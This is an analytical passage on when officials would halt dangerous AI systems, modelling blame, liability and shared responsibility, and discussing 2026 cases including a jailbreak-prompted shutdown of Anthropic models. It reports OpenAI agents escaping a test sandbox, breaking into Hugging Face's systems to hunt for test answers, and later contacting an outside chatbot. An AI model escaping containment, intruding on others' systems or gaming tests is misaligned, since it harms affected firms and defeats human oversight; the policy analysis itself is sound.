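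The effect of legal protection on a decision to halt depends on which error it covers. An official who minds only blame compares the blame for a false alarm (*F*) with the blame for a missed disaster (*M*), so halving both leaves the threshold for halting at 20%. Halving only *F* would lower it to about 11%. But halving both does help the earlier official who also counted public losses, lowering that official's threshold from about 7% to about 4%.

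American federal officials already have much of this protection. People can sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but generally not over decisions that involve policy judgment, and the employees themselves are usually immune. In a 1988 case about a child who had caught polio from a vaccine the government had licensed, the Supreme Court held that the exception for policy judgment does not cover officials who ignore a specific mandatory rule. A secretary of Homeland Security who chose not to use the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would probably be safe from lawsuits, because the bill never requires a shutdown.

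Immunity from lawsuits does not protect an official from losing a job, as Denmark's agriculture minister did over the mink cull.

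## Many hands, and disasters with no survivors to assign blame

Hindsight increases the blame for a missed disaster, but only if people can trace the disaster to somebody and are alive to do so. Both conditions may fail in the worst AI disasters. Many people would have helped to keep the system running, and a large enough disaster would leave no courts, newspapers or voters to punish any of them. Either failure lowers *M*, the blame an official expects for a miss, without changing *F*, the blame for a false alarm.

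### Who let it run?

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, because the person at the top may have known nothing, and blaming everyone ignores how much each person did. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the result, and whether they did so knowingly and freely. Officials then offer matching excuses, such as that someone else would have done the same, that they did not know, or that they had no choice.

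A decision to let an AI system run gives nearly everyone involved an excuse of this kind. The engineers can say that the evaluators passed the system, and the evaluators can say that they only give advice. The executives can say that a competitor would have released something similar. Investors can say that they did not run the company, agencies can say that no law required them to act, and every government can point to a rival state. Most of these excuses would be partly true. A halt order, by contrast, is signed and dated, so the people it hurts know whom to blame.

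Responsibility for a halt can also be shared, as it was when Europe's airspace closed in 2010. In the running example, if five bodies shared the blame for a false alarm while one official bore all the blame for a miss, that official's threshold would fall from 20% to about 5%. Sharing responsibility can also protect people who acted against a danger that did not exist. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (2022) gives the example of the intelligence agencies whose reports had justified the invasion of Iraq. When no weapons of mass destruction turned up, they replied that "everyone had agreed at the time". The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, however, would leave the decision to halt to one secretary.

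### Passing blame on

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how much blame a person escapes by letting someone else decide. Students in Zurich played in groups of four for real money. One player could split 20 points equally, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for that player and a partner and 1 each for the other two. In some versions the first player could also hand the choice to the partner, who then had to choose. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

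First players who chose the unfair split lost 4.27 points on average. When they handed over the choice and the partner chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.31 and the partner lost 3.96. Players seem to have expected this, since only 17% handed over the choice when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. Handing it over was also the most profitable option when punishment was possible. In a version with ten rounds, the punishers never learned to blame the first player more, and first players handed over 53% of choices in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five.

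In this game, blame shifted from one player to the other without shrinking in total. The two players together lost 5.0 points when the first one chose unfairly and 5.3 when the partner did. If the same proportions held for a halt, a minister who delegated the decision would keep about 31% of the blame for a miss and would halt only once the risk reached 45%. The delegate would take about 93% of the blame and halt at about 21%, almost the same threshold as the original official's. Delegation therefore does little harm if the delegate can halt the system, but more if the delegate can only recommend a halt, because the person who can halt it then has much less reason to do so.

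Leaving the choice to chance protected players less than delegating it. In another version, the first player could let a computerised die choose, with a 40% chance of the unfair split. When the die produced that split, the player lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing it directly. An official who gambles on a doubtful system can probably expect less blame than one who knowingly lets a dangerous one run, but much more than one who had a colleague decide.

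### Sharing blame

Many hands usually involve sharing a decision rather than passing it on, and the evidence on sharing is less direct. In a 2019 review, Marwa El Zein, Bahador Bahrami and Ralph Hertwig proposed that people make decisions in groups partly to protect themselves from regret, stress and punishment. El Zein and Bahrami later tested this in *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* (2020). People chose between lotteries either alone or by adding their vote to a group's, in one experiment with 125 people and a repeat with 496. The worse the outcome people had just experienced, the more they switched from deciding alone to deciding with others. Officials may likewise prefer to decide by committee after one of their decisions turns out badly.

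*Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation* suggests that acting as a group spreads responsibility and makes it harder for punishers to work out who did what, which should reduce punishment for everyone in the group.

People are also less likely to act when others could act instead. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Later studies found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies, and responding to a stranger's seizure is very different from making a regulatory decision.

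If five parties share the blame for a miss equally, but the official who orders a halt takes all the blame for a false alarm, *M* falls from 4 to 0.8 and the threshold rises from 20% to 1/1.8, or about 56%. The official would then let the system run even with a 50% chance of disaster.

However, an equal split may assign too little responsibility to whoever acts last. Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring responsibility by how much each player's move raised the probability of the bad result, and this predicted punishment in their games better than measures based on outcomes or intentions. The same measure can be applied to a case where five bodies, one after another, could halt a system that will otherwise cause a disaster, and all let it run.

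| Chance the public gave each body of halting | Share of blame for the first body | Share of blame for the last body | The last body's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 24% | 51% |
| 50% | 3% | 52% | 33% |

If nobody expected any of the five bodies to halt, they share the blame almost equally, but the last one able to stop the disaster takes about half the blame if people expected each to take halting seriously. A few routine halts might raise those expectations and make it harder to excuse the body that failed to order the next one.

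### Disasters too big to punish

Even an official who expected to take all the blame for a disaster might not fear that blame if the disaster would kill the people who could assign it. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, writes about the neglect of such disasters in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each have a reason to take too much. Societies can learn from experience to prevent this overuse because the damage is usually gradual or repeated, but they can't learn that way from a rare catastrophe.

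CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists three causes of neglect:

- **Unavailability.** People tend to worry about dangers they can easily recall, and nobody can recall a catastrophe that has never happened.
- **Mass numbing.** Concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims.
- **Underdeterrence.** The threat of punishment is too weak to discourage people from taking the risk.

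Mass numbing matters even if most people survive. If the public is not a thousand times angrier about a million deaths than about a thousand, *M* will grow more slowly than the harm, and the official's threshold will stay too high. Wiener also argues that the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty, is the best reason to take precautions against such risks.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why liability underdeters people and firms who could cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because a court cannot take more than they have. In another example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it risks only the $100 million.

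Such a company also spends too little on safety. Let *x* be its safety spending, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *l* the harm and *y* the company's assets. The best level of spending for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*l*. A risk-neutral company that is always held liable minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, because it can lose no more than its assets. For example, suppose an accident would cause $5 billion of harm, and a $5 million safety system would cut its chance from 6% to 5%. The system is worth $50 million to society but saves a company with $100 million in assets only $1 million in expected payments, so the company would not buy it.

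The same company might buy the system under a negligence rule, which makes it pay only if it took too little care. If courts would treat the safety system as sufficient care, buying it costs $5 million and removes an expected payment of $6 million (6% of $100 million). Limited punishment therefore deters more when people can avoid it entirely by meeting a clear standard. An official's punishment is limited by the career they have to lose, as a company's is limited by its assets. Blaming people for breaking a clear rule about when to halt may therefore work better than blaming them for whatever happens.

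Insurance does not fully solve the problem, because the companies that most need it have the least reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. Shavell (2005) therefore studied rules that require a minimum level of assets for taking part in a dangerous activity. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, propose charging companies for the part of the expected loss that they could never pay. That would work even for a disaster with no survivors, because companies would pay in advance. But setting the charge for an AI system would require an estimate of the probability of disaster, and experts disagree about that probability.

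Suppose an official cares only about blame and thinks nine in ten of the disasters an AI system might cause would leave nobody able to assign it. The expected blame for a miss falls from 4 to 0.4, and the probability of disaster at which the official would halt the system rises to 1/1.4, or about 71%. If five parties also shared the remaining blame, that threshold would be about 93%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that nine in ten disasters leave nobody to assign blame. Most AI disasters that people worry about, such as an attack on a power grid or a disease that kills millions, would leave plenty of survivors. If only one disaster in ten left nobody to assign blame, the threshold would be about 22%, close to the original 20%. So this problem is serious mainly for systems whose most likely disaster would kill nearly everyone.

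### The official would die too

A disaster that left nobody to assign blame would almost certainly kill the official as well. That gives the official a reason to halt that has nothing to do with blame. Let *s* be the share of disasters that would kill everyone, and let *D* measure how bad the official thinks their own death would be, on the same scale as blame. The official now halts when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + (1 − *s*)*M* + *sD*).

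If *s* is 0.9 and the official minds dying no more than being blamed for a miss, the threshold returns to 20%. Most people mind dying much more. American government agencies value preventing one death at a little over $10 million. If a false alarm would cost an official about $1 million in earnings and reputation, *D* is about 10. If it would cost $100,000, *D* is about 100. These figures are rough, because people who would accept $10,000 for a one-in-a-thousand risk of death might refuse any sum for a one-in-three risk.

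A halt saves the official's life only if it prevents the disaster. If rival companies or countries continue with similar systems, halting one system may barely reduce the danger. The last column gives the results if a halt has only a 1 in 10 chance of preventing the disaster.

| The official's own death compared with the blame for a false alarm (*D*) | Threshold if a halt always works | Threshold if it works 1 time in 10 |
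|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 71% | 71% |
| 4 times as bad | 20% | 57% |
| 10 times as bad | 10% | 43% |
| 100 times as bad | 1.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Self-preservation can therefore fully offset the effect of having no survivors to assign blame. At *D* = 1,000, the official would halt at about the right point for a $10 trillion disaster. This holds in both columns because society's threshold also rises about tenfold, to 1%, if a halt rarely works.

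But the official can lose only one life, just as blame can end only one career. If a $10 billion false alarm is weighed against 8 billion deaths at $10 million each, society's threshold for halting is a risk of about one in 8 million, so the official who halts at 0.1% has a threshold about 9,000 times too high. Pricing lives is a crude way to value extinction, but the price would have to be thousands of times lower to close the gap.

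Fear of death also depends on believing that the danger is real. Pilots who land from unstable approaches risk their own lives too, probably because they see little danger. An official who thinks the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 will not halt the technology under any of the thresholds in the table.

Some people stay at AI companies even though they think the risk is high. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment methods. He put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and he has stayed at the company. His choice could be consistent with wanting to live, since one researcher's departure would not halt anything and his work is meant to reduce the danger. But an executive or a minister who thinks someone worse would replace them could reason the same way.

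### Punishing the smaller incident

In his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that no lawsuit can follow human extinction, and that even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the AI companies responsible. He would therefore let courts add punitive damages for the larger risk when an AI system does a modest amount of harm in a way that could have been far worse.

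For example, suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster that the company that made it could never pay for, and a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident of the same kind. The company escapes an expected loss of $1 billion. To make the company bear that loss, a court would have to add $10 billion ($1 billion / 0.1) to the damages for the small accident. The company would then face an expected bill of $1 billion before any disaster happened, which would give it a reason to halt or repair the system.

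Weil says this can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones and the company can pay the added damages. If the small accident in the example were as unlikely as the disaster, the added damages would have to be $1 trillion, which would again bankrupt the company. He also limits the proposal to cases where the best precautions against the small accident would have reduced the larger danger too. Without that limit, a company could have to pay for a risk that its accident gave no evidence of.

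American courts might not allow such large awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the award in the example is a thousand times the ordinary damages. A commenter on the post suggests joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties. That would help when many parties share responsibility, since the victim would not have to prove each one's share, but it fails if together they cannot pay.

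The same idea could apply to officials. Suppose half of all dangerous systems caused a smaller incident before the final disaster, and the official took the full blame of 4 for each incident. That would add 2 to the expected blame of 0.4 for a disaster that mostly leaves nobody to assign it, lowering the threshold from 71% to about 29%. But people would have to treat a near miss as a failure, which Dillon and Tinsley's participants did not do.

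### One named person

The most direct answer to the problem of many hands is to make a named person responsible for the decision to continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give away control of AI one delegation at a time, in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse. They define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the system in time to change the result, and to answer for failing to do so.

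One proposal asks every organisation that builds or uses frontier AI to name the person responsible for each consequential decision, including the instructions that AI agents carry out. A record made before the decision would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, which manager overrode any warning, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Only the supervisor would know the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object safely. The proposal compares this with a Toyota production line, where any worker may stop the line and nobody may punish them for it.

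Rosenbacke and colleagues have no data on whether people order a halt more or less readily when they are named as responsible for the decision. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. They also concede that too much personal exposure makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend, as when a surgeon keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. With too little exposure, they say, naming someone becomes a formality.

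The running example suggests that a named person would halt more readily than one of five people sharing the blame. If naming someone gives them the full blame for a miss, the threshold for halting falls from 56% back to 20%. If protection for objectors also halves the blame for a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 11%.

Other effects work in the opposite direction:

- **Pressure.** Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a public list of who holds each power also shows where to apply pressure. If customers, investors and politicians doubled the blame for a false alarm by concentrating on one person, the threshold would rise from 20% to 33%.
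- **Scapegoats.** Bartling and Fischbacher's players delegated far more often when they could be punished. Executives may want a named person mainly to take their blame, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on someone senior whom the company cannot replace to erase the trail.
- **Small penalties.** An individual can pay much less than a company. Pommey (2026), an economist in Rome, shows that when those responsible for an accident cannot pay in full, the way a regulator divides the penalties between them matters, although the standard theory says it does not. Naming a person should therefore add to the company's liability without replacing it.

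Whether naming a responsible person helps also depends on whom that person works for. Thiokol's managers signed off on Challenger's launch while their company depended on NASA, whereas Frances Kelsey did not need the approval of thalidomide's manufacturer. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to have an in-house supervisor who can stop certain actions and whom the laboratory neither pays nor can dismiss. They accept that this would require a contract at first and eventually a law.

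A name does not bring back the blame for a disaster that nobody survives, so even a named person would have a 71% threshold if they minded only blame. But a public record also exposes people to blame at the time of the decision. If *B* is the blame for overriding a warning, whatever happens afterwards, the official halts when

*p* > (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *M*).

With *F* = 1 and *M* = 0.4, a *B* of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 71% to 36%, and a *B* of 0.9 lowers it to 7%. If *B* reaches 1, the official halts after every warning. That may be close to what society should want for a possible extinction, but for a modest hazard it would let anyone with a plausible worry stop useful work. The record would therefore need to distinguish warnings of extinction from warnings of ordinary accidents.

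## Frontier AI: the halts of 2026 and which error officials have reason to fear

In June 2026 the US government ordered restrictions that took two frontier AI models offline, because it had heard that someone could get around the safeguards on one of them. In July, AI agents that a different company was testing broke into another firm's computers, and apparently no government ordered that company to stop anything. The June order suggests that officials will halt AI systems too readily, and the July break-in that they will be too slow to halt them.

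### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its most powerful model, in early June. Safeguards passed some questions, including ones about cybersecurity and biology, to an older model. A less restricted version, Mythos 5, went only to selected partners.

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. The letter required the company to get permission before letting any foreign national, wherever they lived, use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic said it could not tell its users apart by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

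An organisation that several news outlets identified as Amazon had told the government about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that could make Fable 5 help with a cyberattack. Japan Today reported that Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and the software flaws it exposed "minor". CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reported that Anthropic also said the government would stop all new releases by frontier AI companies if it applied this standard to everyone.

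Outsiders could not judge the evidence. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, pointed out in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the government had published no technical finding and no threshold that the models had crossed. Anthropic said officials had given it only a verbal account of the jailbreak. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem.

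Many people thought the government had overreacted. More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless because it took tools away from defenders while other models offered similar abilities. Mozilla's Krikorian cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in 2 of 10 attempts and an earlier version of Mythos did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the two models are hard to tell apart. Mozilla had an interest in keeping access, since its engineers had fixed 271 bugs that Mythos found in Firefox.

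Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticises the industry, also objected. In *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, he wrote that officials seemed to have "panicked" over a weakness that essentially every language model shares. He partly blamed Anthropic, saying it had exaggerated the dangers of its products and repeatedly asked for export controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours regulation, said the government should not make such decisions impulsively or out of political favouritism.

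Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen defended the order. Dean Ball, another former Trump adviser, called them intellectually dishonest because they had fiercely attacked regulation under President Biden. David Krueger, an AI researcher who wants a global moratorium, defended the order more consistently, writing in Townhall that it disproved the claim that stopping AI was politically impossible, and that if Anthropic's standard would halt every new model, that would be a good thing.

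The Commerce Department let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Users began to regain access on July 1.

It is unclear whether the halt was a false alarm. Nobody outside the government and Anthropic knows whether someone would have used the jailbreak to do serious harm during those 18 days, or how much the safeguards improved in the meantime.

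Nobody in the administration appears to have lost a post over the June order. In September, President Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). He probably meant the June order, though he may also have been thinking of an earlier quarrel with the company. The people who issued the order faced criticism and some doubt about its legality, while Anthropic and its users bore the direct losses.

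### Blame for doing too little

On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its AI agents were responsible. They had been taking a test of hacking skill and had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that investigators had reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and 13. They believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The agents opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

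The event did little damage relative to the alarm it caused, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued the company on November 16. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them.

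Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80 were not separate confirmed attacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

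Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI had warned for nearly a decade that AI could carry out cyberattacks, but a general warning does not show that anyone could have predicted this attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. That is stronger evidence that the attack was foreseeable, because the June incident would have been a specific warning if OpenAI knew about it before July.

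The fines may not worry OpenAI much. California wants $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and an order to give up profits or change how the company trains its models could cost far more.

Officials have faced milder blame for doing too little. In an AP-NORC poll, 67% of American adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Some would disapprove of almost anything he did, so the figure does not measure blame for any particular decision. Max Stier, who runs the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, said that delay would be "very costly", according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*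 (2026).

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. In September 2026 he ordered officials to study a similar requirement. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributed the reversal to growing public alarm. The veto does not seem to have done him serious harm, since he remains a likely presidential contender.

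Congress moved more slowly. In September the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build in a way for humans to shut down their systems. Democrats won control of both houses in November. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that voters had rejected Big Tech and that 81% of voters in his group's poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. But few candidates would say they oppose AI safety, and voters had many other reasons to change their representatives.

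### Companies that paused themselves

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. In September Amodei called for slower development across the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and said his company would put off selling shares to the public until 2027 because of safety concerns. Elon Musk also supported the call.

Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a "conspiracy" and the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". Some of his allies questioned the executives' motives. Sacks said he would support companies that slowed down because their unreleased models frightened them, a position that leaves each company to make the decision and bear its cost. Executives therefore received both praise and suspicion in public for pausing.

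OpenAI's two-week pause after the July break-in did not protect it from blame either, and California still sued. A company that paused before any incident might receive more credit, or it might puzzle people who had seen nothing go wrong.

California's complaint also describes a later incident, on September 20, in which an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI's rule for alerts, announced in August, requires a pause within an hour of detection unless staff establish that the alert is a false alarm. If the allegation is true and the rule already covered this run, the company broke the rule. OpenAI said afterwards that it was pausing other training and tool use for its most capable models.

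So even staff who had a written rule and had recently been through a notorious incident may have hesitated to stop a run. The delay could have had other causes, such as a monitor that sent its warning to the wrong people. An automatic pause would have avoided both problems.

### Why officials might halt too rarely

The companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book predicts that companies will keep finding reasons not to switch off a dangerous system. The same prediction applies to officials if four premises hold.

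The first is that the system is already running, so halting it is an act and letting it run is the omission. The June order shows that officials will sometimes act anyway, and how they can make a halt look less like their own act. The letter restricted foreign users, and Anthropic then switched off the models for everybody. The government could say the full shutdown was the company's choice, though Anthropic said it had no other way to comply in time.

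The next premise is that a halt causes immediate losses to identifiable users and a powerful company. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion when it lost its two best models, and it said that hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5. Outages in November that affected email, air travel and banking gave the public a sense of what a wider shutdown might do, although officials found no cyberattack behind them.

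Despite its size, Anthropic complied within hours and accepted conditions to get its models back. Its older models kept working, which limited the harm to ordinary users. Users would be angrier if a company had to halt its only model and they had no substitute, or if a government had to shut down every frontier system at once.

Another premise is that rivals will continue, so a halt gives up an advantage without removing the danger. Trump makes this argument about China. Krikorian made a similar one about the June order, noting that two Chinese companies had released capable models for anyone to download at about the same time. A halt that cannot prevent the disaster has less value to society, and officials can use that as an excuse for doing nothing even when a halt would still do more good than harm.

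Rivals may also want to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that governments have more room to cooperate as they come to expect more harm from uncontrolled AI, and that self-interest could lead them to agree a moratorium on superintelligence. A country that expected to lose control of such a system would gain little by building it first. This helps only if its leaders believe in the danger, and Trump said in September that they should not. Krueger suggests getting rid of the computing power behind frontier AI, because other countries could verify that more easily than a promise to stop. No government seems close to doing this.

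The last premise is that nobody can show that a halt prevented a disaster. The June order fits this premise, because its critics and defenders can both point to 18 quiet days. But later incidents may make people more willing to believe a halt was justified. If a new model resembled one that had already escaped its sandbox, an official could cite that escape as a reason for halting the new model.

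### Why officials might halt too often

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had already warned that officials would misuse a kill switch, makes the opposite prediction most clearly. In the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he said the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted towards "taking down Anthropic". The entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky claimed more broadly that any startup building frontier models is now "at the mercy of the government". Their prediction depends mainly on public fear, vivid incidents and how little a government loses by stopping a private product.

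Many Americans fear AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said it was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken September 13 to 15, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

Support for stopping AI development is weaker than fear of AI. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause in development to reduce risks, 31% opposed one and 22% did not know, according to TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026). People on the left supported a pause by 58% to 28%, compared with 44% to 40% on the right. Judging by the title of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll later that week found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

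These poll questions are about AI development in general, whereas a shutdown takes away a product that people use. The drug studies described earlier suggest that people tolerate more risk from something already on the market, so fewer people would probably support switching off a popular model than support a pause. For a better test, pollsters could describe a model that respondents use, give a probability of disaster and ask whether they would accept losing the model for a month. They could then ask how much respondents would blame the official if the warning turned out to be false.

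Fear also matters less to politicians if voters care more about other things. In KALW's *Some AI experts argue Newsom executive order falls short on oversight* (2026), Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, said AI was still not among voters' top ten concerns. Krueger says AI has risen within a year from near the bottom of the list to above climate change and abortion. Both could be right. An official might expect little electoral reward for a sensible halt and still expect ruin after a catastrophe.

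Vivid incidents can push officials to act, as Newsom's reversal shows. But the July break-in led to investigations, bills and a lawsuit, and apparently to no compulsory halt. OpenAI itself paused some work and strengthened its safeguards, so the government had less to stop. Even so, the most vivid AI incident of the year is poor evidence that officials will halt systems too readily.

The June halt did the government little harm. Anthropic lost the use of its models, and the administration had already ended its own contracts with the company. But governments want the economic growth and military advantages they expect from AI. Trump had delayed signing the June 2 executive order, which set up a voluntary review of new models, because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership. If agencies and hospitals come to depend on a frontier model, a government that halts it will disrupt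 its own work too.

Bill Gates gives a different reason to doubt the need for emergency shutdowns. He thinks the debate about kill switches misunderstands the present technology, because in his view AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being switched off. He prefers mandatory monitoring, but that addresses a different part of the problem from shutdown powers, since somebody still has to decide what to do when monitoring raises an alarm.

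### How much the June order proves

The June case is a weak test of whether officials will be too slow to halt an AI system that is escaping human control. The government feared that people would misuse Fable 5, which was still doing what its users told it. A jailbreak is also easier for an official to understand than an early sign that a model is deceiving its monitors. The order did nothing about the danger inside company laboratories, where the July agents were running.

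Anthropic had also been fighting the government for guarantees that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk. A federal judge blocked those measures, calling them "Orwellian", and the government appealed. Krueger accepts that some people will see the June order as a way to punish Anthropic, but thinks the executive order signed ten days earlier shows a real change of mind about risk.

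The quarrel with Anthropic makes the June order weaker evidence that the government is quick to halt AI systems. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the government is quick or slow to do so. If a quick government would have issued the order half the time and a slow one only a tenth of the time, the order raises the probability that the government is quick from 50% to 83%. But if the quarrel gave even a slow government a 40% chance of issuing it, the probability rises only to 56%. These figures are invented, but only implausible ones would make a single order against a political opponent very informative.

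The quarrel shows that the blame for a false alarm can depend on which company is halted. In the running example, a false alarm brings blame of 1, a miss brings 4, and the official halts at a 20% risk of disaster. If the official's supporters dislike a company, a false alarm there might bring only half the usual blame, and the threshold falls to 0.5/4.5, or about 11%. If the company is a political ally, the blame might double, and the threshold rises to 2/6, or about 33%. If the evidence showed a 20% risk at both companies, the official would halt the opponent's system and let the ally's system run.

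That would be a serious problem even if officials were, on average, neither too quick nor too slow to order halts. The most dangerous system might belong to the company with the best political connections. Companies would also learn that friendly relations with the government protect them more than good safeguards do.

Trump's changing views add another difficulty. *Donald Trump proposes a 'kill switch' for AI* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that he said in April there "should be" a kill switch for AI. In June his administration used export rules to force two models offline, and in September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A future official may have more stable views, or may face more pressure from a president whose views shift.

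### Three parts of California's proposal

On November 16, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommendations it drew up with emergency officials and outside experts. They would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

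Developers would have to act first. They would prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, covering steps such as stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access, and independent experts would test those plans regularly. The state would intervene if a developer could not or would not control the danger, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. An official could then tell the public that the developer had already had a chance to act. But giving it that chance takes time, and a developer that downplays the danger could persuade the official to wait.

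To halt a model, California would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to halt. If a court demanded evidence that a catastrophe was more likely than not, officials could not lawfully act on a 0.1% risk of a $10 trillion disaster, which society should accept as sufficient grounds for a halt. The wording about loss of control is more flexible, because there could be compelling evidence that a risk exists even if its probability is only 5%. Lawmakers could state the probability they have in mind.

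**The least restrictive measure.** Officials would have to choose the mildest step that would remove the danger. This should reduce the harm and blame from a false alarm, but it also lets officials choose a step that is too weak. Suppose a partial measure, such as cutting a model's internet access, does half the harm and brings half the blame of a full shutdown if the alarm is false. It prevents four disasters in five, and the official takes the full blame of 4 for the one it misses. If a disaster costs $10 trillion and a full shutdown costs $10 billion, the best choices are as follows.

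| Chance of disaster | Best for society | Best for an official who minds only blame |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06% | Continue | Continue |
| 0.06% to 0.25% | Partial measure | Continue |
| 0.25% to 14% | Full shutdown | Continue |
| 14% to 38% | Full shutdown | Partial measure |
| Above 38% | Full shutdown | Full shutdown |

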